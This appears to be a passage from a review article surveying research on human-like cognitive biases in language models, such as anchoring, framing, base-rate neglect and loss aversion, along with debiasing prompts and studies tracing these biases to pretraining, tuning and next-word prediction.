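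There is much less later work on the SNARC effect. Crump Lab (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to simulate participants in an odd-or-even task and make up their reaction times. Of the 17 simulated participants with usable data, 13 showed the effect, which would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. But the prompt asked for data like those of people, so the model may have drawn on descriptions of such experiments in its training data. "Left" also always meant odd and "right" even, so differences between particular numbers could have produced the result.

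### Reasoning length as a new stand-in

Reasoning models write more before answering some questions than others, which provides a closer measure to reaction time than confidence does. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that the length of a model's reasoning predicted people's reaction times, both within and across types of problem. According to MIT News, arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most.

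The similarity does not hold for mistakes. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problem. Models wrote more when they got it wrong, whereas people spent less time on it, perhaps because they gave up or guessed.

The measure also works less well on simpler tasks like those Shaki and colleagues borrowed. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested models and people on made-up words. OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned longer on items that took people longer, but this correspondence did not hold generally across the reasoning models.

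## Errors of judgement, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

Shaki and colleagues looked mainly at how confidently GPT-3 gave correct answers. Most research on biases in language models looks at wrong or inconsistent answers, often using vignettes that psychologists wrote in the 1970s and 1980s for human subjects. The findings seem to conflict. Anchoring, which Shaki and colleagues did not find in GPT-3, is strong in some later models and absent in others.

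### Six biases and how to test for them

| Bias | Test item | Typical biased response |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Does a stranger own more or fewer than X books? How many exactly? | A higher estimate when X is higher |
| Framing | How good is a medicine that helped 70 of 100 patients, or one that failed to help 30 of 100? | A better rating for the first |
| Base-rate neglect | A test for a rare disease is positive. How likely is the disease? | A probability close to the test's accuracy |
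| Conjunction error | Is Linda, a former student activist, more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist? | The second |
| Endowment effect | What is the least you would accept for your mug, and the most you would pay for the same mug? | A higher price for selling |
| Loss aversion | Would you take a coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100? | Refusing |

The conjunction error breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Refusing the coin flip gives up an average gain of $5 but breaks no such rule, and a cautious person might still refuse.

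Base-rate neglect is easiest to see in numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses tests that detect, for example, 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have a disease. The test finds 9 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore

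9 / (9 + 99) = 8.3%

Someone who neglects the base rate might answer 90 percent. The correct answer rises to 50 percent if 10 percent of people have the disease, and to 79 percent if 30 percent have it.

In terms of odds, a positive result always multiplies the odds of illness by 90/10 = 9, so

ln(odds after the test) = ln(odds before the test) + ln(9)

Jhang uses this to measure the bias by fitting a line to a model's answers at different base rates. A slope of 1 means the answers change with the base rate as they should, and a slope of 0 means the base rate has no effect on them.

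### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

In *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 such vignettes. The model did about as well as people or better, and like most people it got the Linda problem wrong. But small changes to the vignettes could cause large errors, so some of its good answers may have depended on familiar wording.

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models…* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested language models on questions that invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. In OpenAI's earlier models, these intuitive errors became more common as the models grew,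 presumably because a model has to understand a question fairly well before it can make the intuitive mistake. The errors largely disappeared in ChatGPT, even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning.

Other biases persisted. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) found several in GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The researchers wrote new vignettes, partly because ChatGPT avoided questions about money and partly because its training data probably included the famous ones. They had first tried the Linda problem, which ChatGPT consistently got wrong. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT answered correctly. The researchers suggest that human feedback might have corrected the error.

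They gave similar vignettes to people recruited online:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of books after an anchor of 10 to 20 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| Estimated number of books after an anchor of 100 to 200 | 106.0 | 80.5 |
| Rating of a medicine that helped 70 of 100 patients (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Rating of a medicine that did not help 30 of 100 (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Thought a woman reading in a café was more likely "an artist who likes to read" than "an artist" | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
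| Rejected a cheaper, better-rated phone because one had broken | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Kept the older of two identical rare coins | 37 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

GPT-3.5 was biased in the same direction as people on every test, usually more strongly. Its answers also varied less. It rated the medicine 5 in all 11 trials with the positive description and 4 in all 11 with the negative one.

The coin test is weak evidence of an endowment effect. In the test, a collector who found one coin two years ago and an identical one today must give one to a museum. The collector owns both coins, so the question doesn't compare owning something with not owning it. Since the coins are identical, keeping either one is rational, and most people explained their choice by their attachment to the older coin.

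Most of these vignettes have no answer that a model could calculate, unlike the bat and ball problem. This may be why Suri and colleagues found biases in the same generation of models that made few errors in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests.

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in one study, *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that matter in operations management, using standard vignettes and versions about business problems such as managing inventory. The models showed the human bias in nearly half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a clear mathematical solution, but more biased on questions of preference.

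### Preferences and beliefs

Bini and colleagues examined this split in 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, released between 2022 and 2024. From each company they took a large model, a smaller model of the same generation and an older one. They chose 16 questions from the psychology literature, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human error) or neither.

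The table shows how often the four large models gave the human-like answer to five of the questions:

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: Kahneman and Tversky's pair about gains and losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Preference: loss aversion | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Belief: base rates | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Belief: conjunction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
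| Belief: anchoring | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the remaining answers were rational, but Claude 3 Opus never answered the base-rate question correctly. Its other 90 answers were wrong in ways not typical of people.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to each of the ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Across the four companies, the large models gave rational answers 23 percentage points less often than the older models on preference questions, but 41 points more often on belief questions. The large models also gave rational answers less often than the smaller ones on preference questions and more often on belief questions.

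Repeating the questions produced thousands of answers but added little information, because in 52 of the 64 combinations of large model and question, all 100 answers fell into the same class. The finding about preferences therefore depends on six questions, some of them famous. The models could have learned the accepted solutions to the belief questions from textbooks, but textbooks that discuss the preference questions also report what most people choose.

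A forecasting task gives better evidence on beliefs, because Bini and colleagues generated new data for it. Each value in a series was the previous value multiplied by a number ρ, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0.2, a value of 50 should on average lead to a value of 10. People tend to expect too much of the previous value to carry over, and so did the three smaller models that could read charts. The three larger models were close to correct for the next value. Five steps ahead, almost none of the original 50 should remain (0.2⁵ × 50 = 0.016), but the larger models expected far too much to remain. Telling them the equation also made their forecasts of the next value more biased, although it had not affected people's forecasts.

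### Does more reasoning help?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If written reasoning works like deliberation, models should become less biased as they reason more. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026) tested this prediction with 12,350 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

The 30 vignettes, five for each of six biases, came from a large benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Each puts the model in the role of a manager and has two versions, one with a feature that should trigger the bias and one without. The model answers by choosing one of 7 or 11 numbered options. The bias score is

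s = k × (average option with the trigger − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction expected of people. On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.2 is a shift of two options.

When the direction of the shifts is ignored, the reasoning models' bias scores were on average 0.031 higher than those of the matched models without reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074. More reasoning also did not reliably reduce anchoring or any of the other five biases.

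The amount of reasoning varied less than planned. The study set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but Claude used only 437 to 620 tokens on average, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit and had no option to turn reasoning off. The best evidence therefore comes from Claude, which showed about the same bias with no reasoning as with several hundred tokens of it. Much longer reasoning might still reduce the bias.

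The direction of the shifts was more surprising:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment (continuing because of past investment) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |

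Only anchoring went in the human direction. Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion went the opposite way in all seven models, but only the framing result was statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Each bias was tested with five vignettes, so a few unusual ones can have a large influence.

A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has overcorrected for a bias. The study treats any difference between a model's answers to the two versions as a bias because both versions should contain the same relevant information. But it also notes that an agent who maximised average winnings would get the negative score for loss aversion. In that test the two versions do differ in something relevant, so the models may just have calculated correctly.

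Some availability vignettes have a similar problem. In one from the same benchmark, a manager judges whether a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The version with the trigger adds that a competitor's similar line raised its market share by 25 percent, which a sensible manager would take into account.

The study also had no human participants, so the "human direction" is only the benchmark's prediction. Some vignettes reverse the answer scale between versions, and the scoring has to correct for this. People's answers to the same 30 vignettes would show whether the reversed framing effect is real or comes from how the benchmark codes answers.

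### Instructions meant to correct biases

Bini and colleagues told the 12 models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility theory. This raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. Telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered that share by 4 points on preference questions.

More detailed help did not work better. On three questions about risky choices, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no reliable difference compared with the short instruction. The researchers then replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like answers rose by 20 points. The summary may have acted as a description of how to answer, despite the warning.

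General instructions to be objective have mixed effects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on all 30 biases in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. The instruction told the models to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and evaluate every option fairly. The table shows how often a model's answer matched the one it gave without the bias trigger:

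| Bias | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overrating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling winning investments and keeping losing ones) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

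The instruction helped with framing, but still only about a quarter of the answers matched. Averaged over the 30 biases, the instruction lowered the match by 4.4 points. Some of this drop may not reflect more bias, because any change in the answer lowers the match. For example, if the instruction made a model more cautious in general, its answers would match less often even if the trigger had lost its influence.

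The study's largest improvement was for a different kind of bias, a preference for the first option in opinion questions, where independence from position rose by 40.5 points. However, the example that Huang and colleagues print both reorders the options and adds a note that their order is random. A model that always chose "get better" would seem to favour the first option if that answer always came first, and this apparent bias would shrink once the order varied. The note may therefore account for little of the improvement.

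Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by changing the internal activity of the Llama and Qwen models, which lowered the models' bias score by 26 to 32 percent. But changes in random directions worked almost as well, with a difference of only 1.6 percent. In Qwen, the change meant to reduce judgement biases also lowered performance on other tests by 19 points. Both results could occur if the changes disrupt many of the model's answers.

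In a November 2026 study, Jhang tested another correction, asking models for five estimates with weights instead of a single estimate and taking the weighted average. Averaging two guesses by the same person can improve accuracy because some of the errors cancel out. In one vignette, a keen hiker called Tomasz photographs birds and keeps a list of every species he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol put the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2 percent. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

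Here the extra estimates barely changed the answer. A model writes all five in one reply, so each can depend on the ones before it. Like the repeated prompts in the GPT-3 experiments, correlated estimates count for less than independent ones. If the correlation were 0.9, a value chosen only for illustration, the same formula would make five estimates worth about 1.1 independent ones. An error that all five share, such as a pull towards an anchor, doesn't shrink.

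The results differed between models. Jhang planned 45 tests in advance, some for the biases themselves and others for the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven showed a reliable effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. Asking for five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points when the model was told that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, a question whose correct answer is 100 percent. On the same question, it reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

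In a later experiment, Jhang found that merely asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error on base-rate problems by 2.75 points and widened the gap between positive and negative wordings by 3.88. Using the weights in the average, instead of counting all estimates equally, changed these figures by less than 0.07 points.

Spelling out the calculation looks more promising for problems that have a correct answer. In a small pilot with base-rate problems told as stories, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave one estimate and 19.3 when it gave five. A prompt that focused on how the evidence should change the probability lowered the error to 6.4. But for Qwen3-8B, giving five estimates reduced the error from 29.9 to 18.3. These figures are rough because each condition had only four problems.

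Even an ordinary message earlier in the conversation can change the measured bias. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested eight models, mostly from 2024, with no earlier message, a neutral one or one that showed a human bias. This splits the total change in bias into two parts:

total change = effect of a neutral message + further effect of biased content

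For Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, this was 0.086 − 0.035 = 0.051. A neutral message increased bias in seven of the eight models. A biased message increased it reliably less than a neutral one did in five models. The researchers suggest that the models recognise an openly biased message and resist it. They measured only the size of the shifts, so a shift away from the human direction also counts as an increase in bias.

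### Why studies of anchoring disagree

The studies of anchoring used very different tasks:

| Model | What it estimated | Where the anchor came from | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | The length of a random string | A variable in a few lines of code | None |
| GPT-3.5 | The number of books a stranger owns | A random number the model had just chosen | Strong |
| Four large models of 2023 and 2024 | A percentage, in a question based on a 1974 experiment | The question | From none to 100% of answers |
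| Seven models and settings of 2025 | Quantities in a manager's decision | The scenario | Moderate in all seven |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Facts | A random-number generator | Small |
| Qwen3-8B | Facts | A random-number generator | Almost complete |

One way to compare them is to treat an estimate as a mixture of the model's own guess and the anchor:

estimate = (1 − w) × own guess + w × anchor

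If a high and a low anchor have the same weight w, the own guess cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

w = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In Suri and colleagues' test, the anchors were random numbers from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. The ratio w is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Assuming the anchors averaged 15 and 150, w was (106.0 − 20.8) / 135 = 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and 0.43 for people. Jhang calculates the same ratio from logarithms, using anchors 1.5 times too high and 1.5 times too low. It was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b. Asking for five estimates lowered it to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and raised it to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b.

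A model that can recall the answer can answer without the anchor. In preliminary checks, Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already recall too many of the facts for a fair test. Questions about a stranger's bookshelf or a manager's decision have no fact to recall, so the anchor has more influence. GPT-3 couldn't recall the length of the string it was asked about either, but the anchor in that question was easy to ignore.

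Knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b did not fail the check for known facts, yet their answers hardly moved towards the anchors. Jhang had told both models that the anchors came from an unrelated random generator, which may be why they had little effect. However, GPT-3.5's answers moved towards a random number that it had generated itself.

The type of question may also explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang cites one study that found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and another that found less in reasoning models during price negotiations. A third found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to reason or to ignore the anchor. Reasoning can help a model recall or calculate an answer, but it can't supply information that the question leaves out. A number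 in a business scenario might also be a reasonable hint about what the writer considers normal, in which case following it would not be a mistake.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* also had the models restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five vignettes, but only by an average of 0.015, about 9 percent of the effect. The drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). A more useful test would keep the anchor and wording the same and compare questions a model can answer with questions it can't.

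### Which biases remain in current models?

Anchoring is the human bias with the best evidence of persisting, at least for estimates without a known answer. The evidence for this in reasoning models comes from those released in 2025. In models from late 2026, Jhang tested anchoring only on factual questions.

Language models now largely avoid base-rate neglect in problems that state all the numbers. In Jhang's preliminary checks, all six model settings, including the small Qwen3-8B, had slopes close to the correct value of 1, so Jhang dropped the planned tests of this bias. Smaller models can still make errors when the numbers are part of a longer text, as they did in the pilot with stories.

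The conjunction error has become less common. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its higher setting, on average gave the combination a lower probability than its less likely part, as they should. Jhang also cites a study in which GPT-5 made the error in 18.8 percent of its judgements, compared with 58.5 percent for people. Seeing the related statements together helps models avoid the error. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini judged each statement in a separate call, they gave the combination a probability 2.3 to 3.4 points higher, relative to its less likely part, than when they judged all the statements at once.

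Jhang found no reliable preference for the status quo or for a default option. These tests are related to the endowment effect, but Jhang asked the model which option would be better for someone else, not what it would give up or pay. The results therefore can't show whether the effect that Suri and colleagues reported has disappeared.

Framing and loss aversion are harder to classify. The reversed framing effect in the 2025 models could be an overcorrection, but checking this would require comparing the models with people on the same vignettes. The reversed loss aversion may only result from calculating average winnings.

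Hindsight bias is a clearer case of overshooting. Jhang first asked how likely an outcome was, then revealed that it had happened and told the model to ignore this and judge from the situation alone. People typically raise their estimate, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered theirs. Allowing for sampling error, the drop was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Sonnet and 2.4 for Gemini at its higher setting.

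The instruction to ignore the outcome may have caused part of this. Without it, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher, which could account for much of its drop. At the higher setting, Gemini's estimates were only 0.9 points higher without it, so most of Gemini's overshoot must have another cause.

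## Where human-like biases in judgement come from

A language model's human-like biases in judgement could have at least four causes. The model could copy people's biased choices from its training text, or copy research papers that describe such choices. Instruction tuning could add the biases. They could also be shortcuts that a system with limited computation learns when it is trained to predict text, even if the text contains no biased choices.

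Each cause calls for a different experiment:

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Copying people's biased choices | Train two models from scratch on the same text, but remove such choices for one of them |
| Copying research papers about bias | Do the same, but remove only the papers, or add papers about an invented bias |
| Instruction tuning and human feedback | Compare a model before and after tuning, and tune several base models on the same data |
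| Shortcuts from prediction with limited computation | Train a model on text without biased choices, see whether biases appear anyway, then vary how hard the questions are |

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers mostly put the biased material in the prompt or tune an existing base model again.

### Copying choices described in the prompt

In August 2026, Yechiam and Tarabeih reported experiments on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024, in *Mimicry Without Understanding*. They told the models that a country had two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchanged one to one. They added that people "tend to treat them differently" and, for example, prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. In half of the 400 runs, they reversed the stated preferences.

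The models then chose between a lottery, with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a certain amount in one of the currencies. When the certain amount was 10, 37.5 percent of the runs followed the popular currency, and they lost nothing by it because both currencies are worth the same. When the certain amount was 5, 17 percent of the runs still did. Preferring Tenits doesn't justify taking the 5 Tenits, because the lottery pays 5 Tenits plus 5 Tanas on average. Caution doesn't explain the result either, because the models were less willing to take the same certain amount in the unpopular currency.

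A second experiment changed only the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would choose the 12 Tenits, so this choice does not imply a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured the chosen currency about as strongly as before (Cohen's d was 0.72; the paper gives both 0.61 and 0.82 for the first experiment). In its written answers, GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

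Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without working out what it implies. But the second prompt still stated that people treat the currencies differently, and all its examples favoured the same one. A human reader might well think the examples illustrated that statement and make the same inference. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would do better.

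### Loss aversion that follows the paper in the prompt

The other experiments measured loss aversion with a coefficient, λ, the gain needed to make up for a loss of $1. A coin flip that wins G or loses L is worth taking if G is greater than λ × L. The largest loss a player accepts for a given gain therefore gives an estimate of λ.

Suppose the possible gain is always $6, and a player accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5. Accepting the $4 loss means that λ is below 6/4 = 1.5, and refusing the $5 loss means that it is above 6/5 = 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint:

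λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

This player gives a loss about a third more weight than an equal gain. Because the losses rise in whole dollars, a player with no loss aversion doesn't score exactly 1. That player is indifferent to a coin flip that wins or loses $6, and scores 1.10 after refusing it, or 0.93 after accepting it and refusing a loss of $7. Scores from 0.93 to 1.10 are therefore not evidence of bias.

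In one experiment, the prompt described a fictional study in which people were either loss averse or "gain seeking". Qwen's average coefficient was 1.74 with the loss-averse description and 0.93 to 0.94 with the gain-seeking one. A model that copied the majority's answer to each bet, and accepted the one bet on which people were evenly split, would have almost the same coefficients, 1.75 and 0.93. GPT-4o's coefficient changed less, from 1.22–1.26 to 1.07. The size of the fictional study (10,583 participants or 43) made no significant difference.

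The researchers then used real papers, three meta-analyses that disagree about how loss averse people are. Brown and colleagues found an average coefficient of 1.96 in 150 studies, and Walasek and colleagues found 1.31 in 17. Yechiam and Zeif re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data and found only 1.07 for bets with gains and losses of equal size. The models' own coefficients followed the same order:

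| Paper in the prompt | People | GPT-4o (abstract) | GPT-4o (full paper) | Qwen (abstract) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | In between | In between | In between |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o became strongly loss averse after reading Brown and colleagues' paper, although the paper presents loss aversion as a bias. But the prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided below", and that information was a report of how people bet, so answering as those people did was a reasonable way to follow the instruction.

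These experiments changed the prompt but not the training data. In the control condition, with no paper about loss aversion in the prompt, GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09, within the range for an unbiased player, and Qwen was slightly gain seeking. GPT-4o was almost certainly trained on many such papers, so its result gives a reason to doubt Yechiam and Tarabeih's suggestion that papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies.

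The experiments support the idea that a description of a bias can work as an instruction to show it. This would explain why Bini and colleagues' models gave more human-like answers after reading a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, despite a warning to avoid the mistakes. But when GPT-4o answered all the bets together instead of one at a time, the description of people's behaviour affected its answer only for the bet with equal gains and losses, where expected value favours neither answer.

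### Models before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions. One test was for the certainty effect. In one question, a model chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. In the other, both chances are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Expected utility theory requires the same choice both times, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.

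Another test was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The score for each bias is the difference in how often a model picks a particular answer with and without the feature that should trigger the bias:

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias (invalid arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| text-davinci-002, tuned | 0.24 | 0.55 |
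| text-davinci-003, tuned with human feedback | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, tuned | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its base model, though the difference in the certainty effect between T5 and Flan-T5 wasn't significant. Results were more mixed for the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to buy the similar but better one. The certainty effect was stronger in text-davinci-003 than in text-davinci-002, which suggests that human feedback adds to it, but OpenAI has not published exactly how the two models differ.

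A base model can score near 0 without being rational, because a model that ignores the content of a question can't be influenced by how the question is worded. In the decoy test, base GPT-3 almost always chose the last option, whatever it was.

Mistral may have had the certainty effect before tuning. When Itzhak and colleagues showed the base model a few unrelated choices before the test, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. These examples could teach the model the format of the task but not a preference for certainty. However, the other base models' scores stayed low, and the researchers left open whether the biases come from pretraining (the initial training on text) or from tuning.

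### Exchanging the tuning data

Two years later, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by tuning two base models on each other's data. OLMo-7B's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5-11B's had used Flan, a collection of language tasks. The researchers tuned each base model three times on each collection, using different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

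If the biases came from the tuning data, models tuned on the same collection should have similar biases. If they came from pretraining, models with the same base should. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the average distance between points:

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
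| Tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with the same base model were about 11 percent closer to each other than to the rest, compared with about 4 percent for models with the same tuning data. The base model mattered more, but neither factor divided the models into clearly separate groups. Some of the remaining variation was due to chance, since a bias could be near 0 with one random seed and much higher with another.

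The direction of two biases also depended mainly on the base model. With their original tuning data, T5 models showed the certainty effect and one form of belief bias in the human direction, while OLMo models showed the reverse. After the exchange of tuning data, most T5 models still had positive scores and most OLMo models had negative ones.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. However, OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and training text, so the experiment can't show that the text is responsible. To save money, the researchers also tuned only a small set of added weights, which may have limited the effect of tuning. This limitation is less serious because they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose weights had all been tuned.

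The two studies can both be right. The exchange compared only models that had gone through some tuning, so it shows which biases depend on the base model but not how much tuning in general adds. Tuning may bring out tendencies that the base model already has but doesn't show when it hardly follows the question.

More direct evidence for this comes from how models respond to hints such as "I think the answer is B". *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never gave up a correct answer because of such hints. But *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that most base models do follow them in plain text. The effects of four kinds of hint depended largely on the same few attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between positions in the text. Tuning a base model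 on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, was enough to activate these heads in chats. Tuning can therefore bring out a bias that its examples don't contain. In almost every comparison, a final stage of reinforcement learning made the hints more influential.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) distinguish biases that persist when the wording changes from those that don't. They gave Olmo-3-7B 4,442 requests, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", at four stages of training. They counted an answer as a bias if the model gave it in at least 20 of 30 runs, and then asked the same question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation.

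| Stage of Olmo-3-7B | Biases that survive rewording | Biases that depend on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After supervised tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all tuning | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the biases that tuning added depend on the wording. The more robust a tuned model's favourite answer was, the more likely the base model was to share it. Vo and colleagues could trace only a few favourites, including the number 42, to a single tuning example. These favourites are arbitrary preferences, not errors of judgement, but the same test could show which judgement biases depend on how a vignette is phrased.

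The origin may also depend on the kind of bias. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked social biases, such as stereotypes, through more than 780 saved versions of models and found that these biases appear early in pretraining and then stay largely stable. But *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces bias about international conflicts to the stages after pretraining. These findings may not apply to anchoring or framing.

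### Biases from predicting text

A model might also develop a human-like bias without copying anyone's mistake. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argue that researchers should understand models through the task that shaped them, predicting the next word of internet text. A system built for one purpose can have odd weaknesses when used for another, and they compare these weaknesses with back pain in people, whose spines evolved for walking on four legs.

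Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of an answer given a question is proportional to

P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The second factor is how common the answer is as a piece of text. When only one answer fits the question, as in decoding a cipher, this factor shouldn't matter. But models estimate imperfectly how well each answer fits, so wrong answers keep some probability and common wording gains an advantage.

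For example, when GPT-4 decoded a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 rated "chanted" as nine times as good a match for the coded letters as "changed", but that "changed" is 20 times as common in such a sentence. "Changed" would then be 20/9, or about 2.2, times as probable as "chanted".

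McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages in a cipher that moves each letter 13 places when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. It decoded at least half of the messages when the shift was 1, 3 or 13 places, the three most common shifts online. It decoded fewer than 3 percent for every other shift, although a person who can shift letters by 13 places can normally shift them by 12 as well.

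OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did much better on many of these tasks, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that it was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. This is good evidence that training on prediction still affects models that have also been trained in other ways. McCoy and colleagues did not study instruction tuning, which they expected to matter less because it is much shorter.

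They also didn't test judgement biases, so applying the argument to these is an extrapolation. In the Linda problem, the description of a student activist makes the word "feminist" a likely continuation. A model that rates statements by how likely the text is, rather than how likely it is to be true, would choose "bank teller and feminist" even if its training data had no examples of people making this mistake. Word statistics could therefore produce the human pattern without imitation, as with the distance effect in GPT-3.

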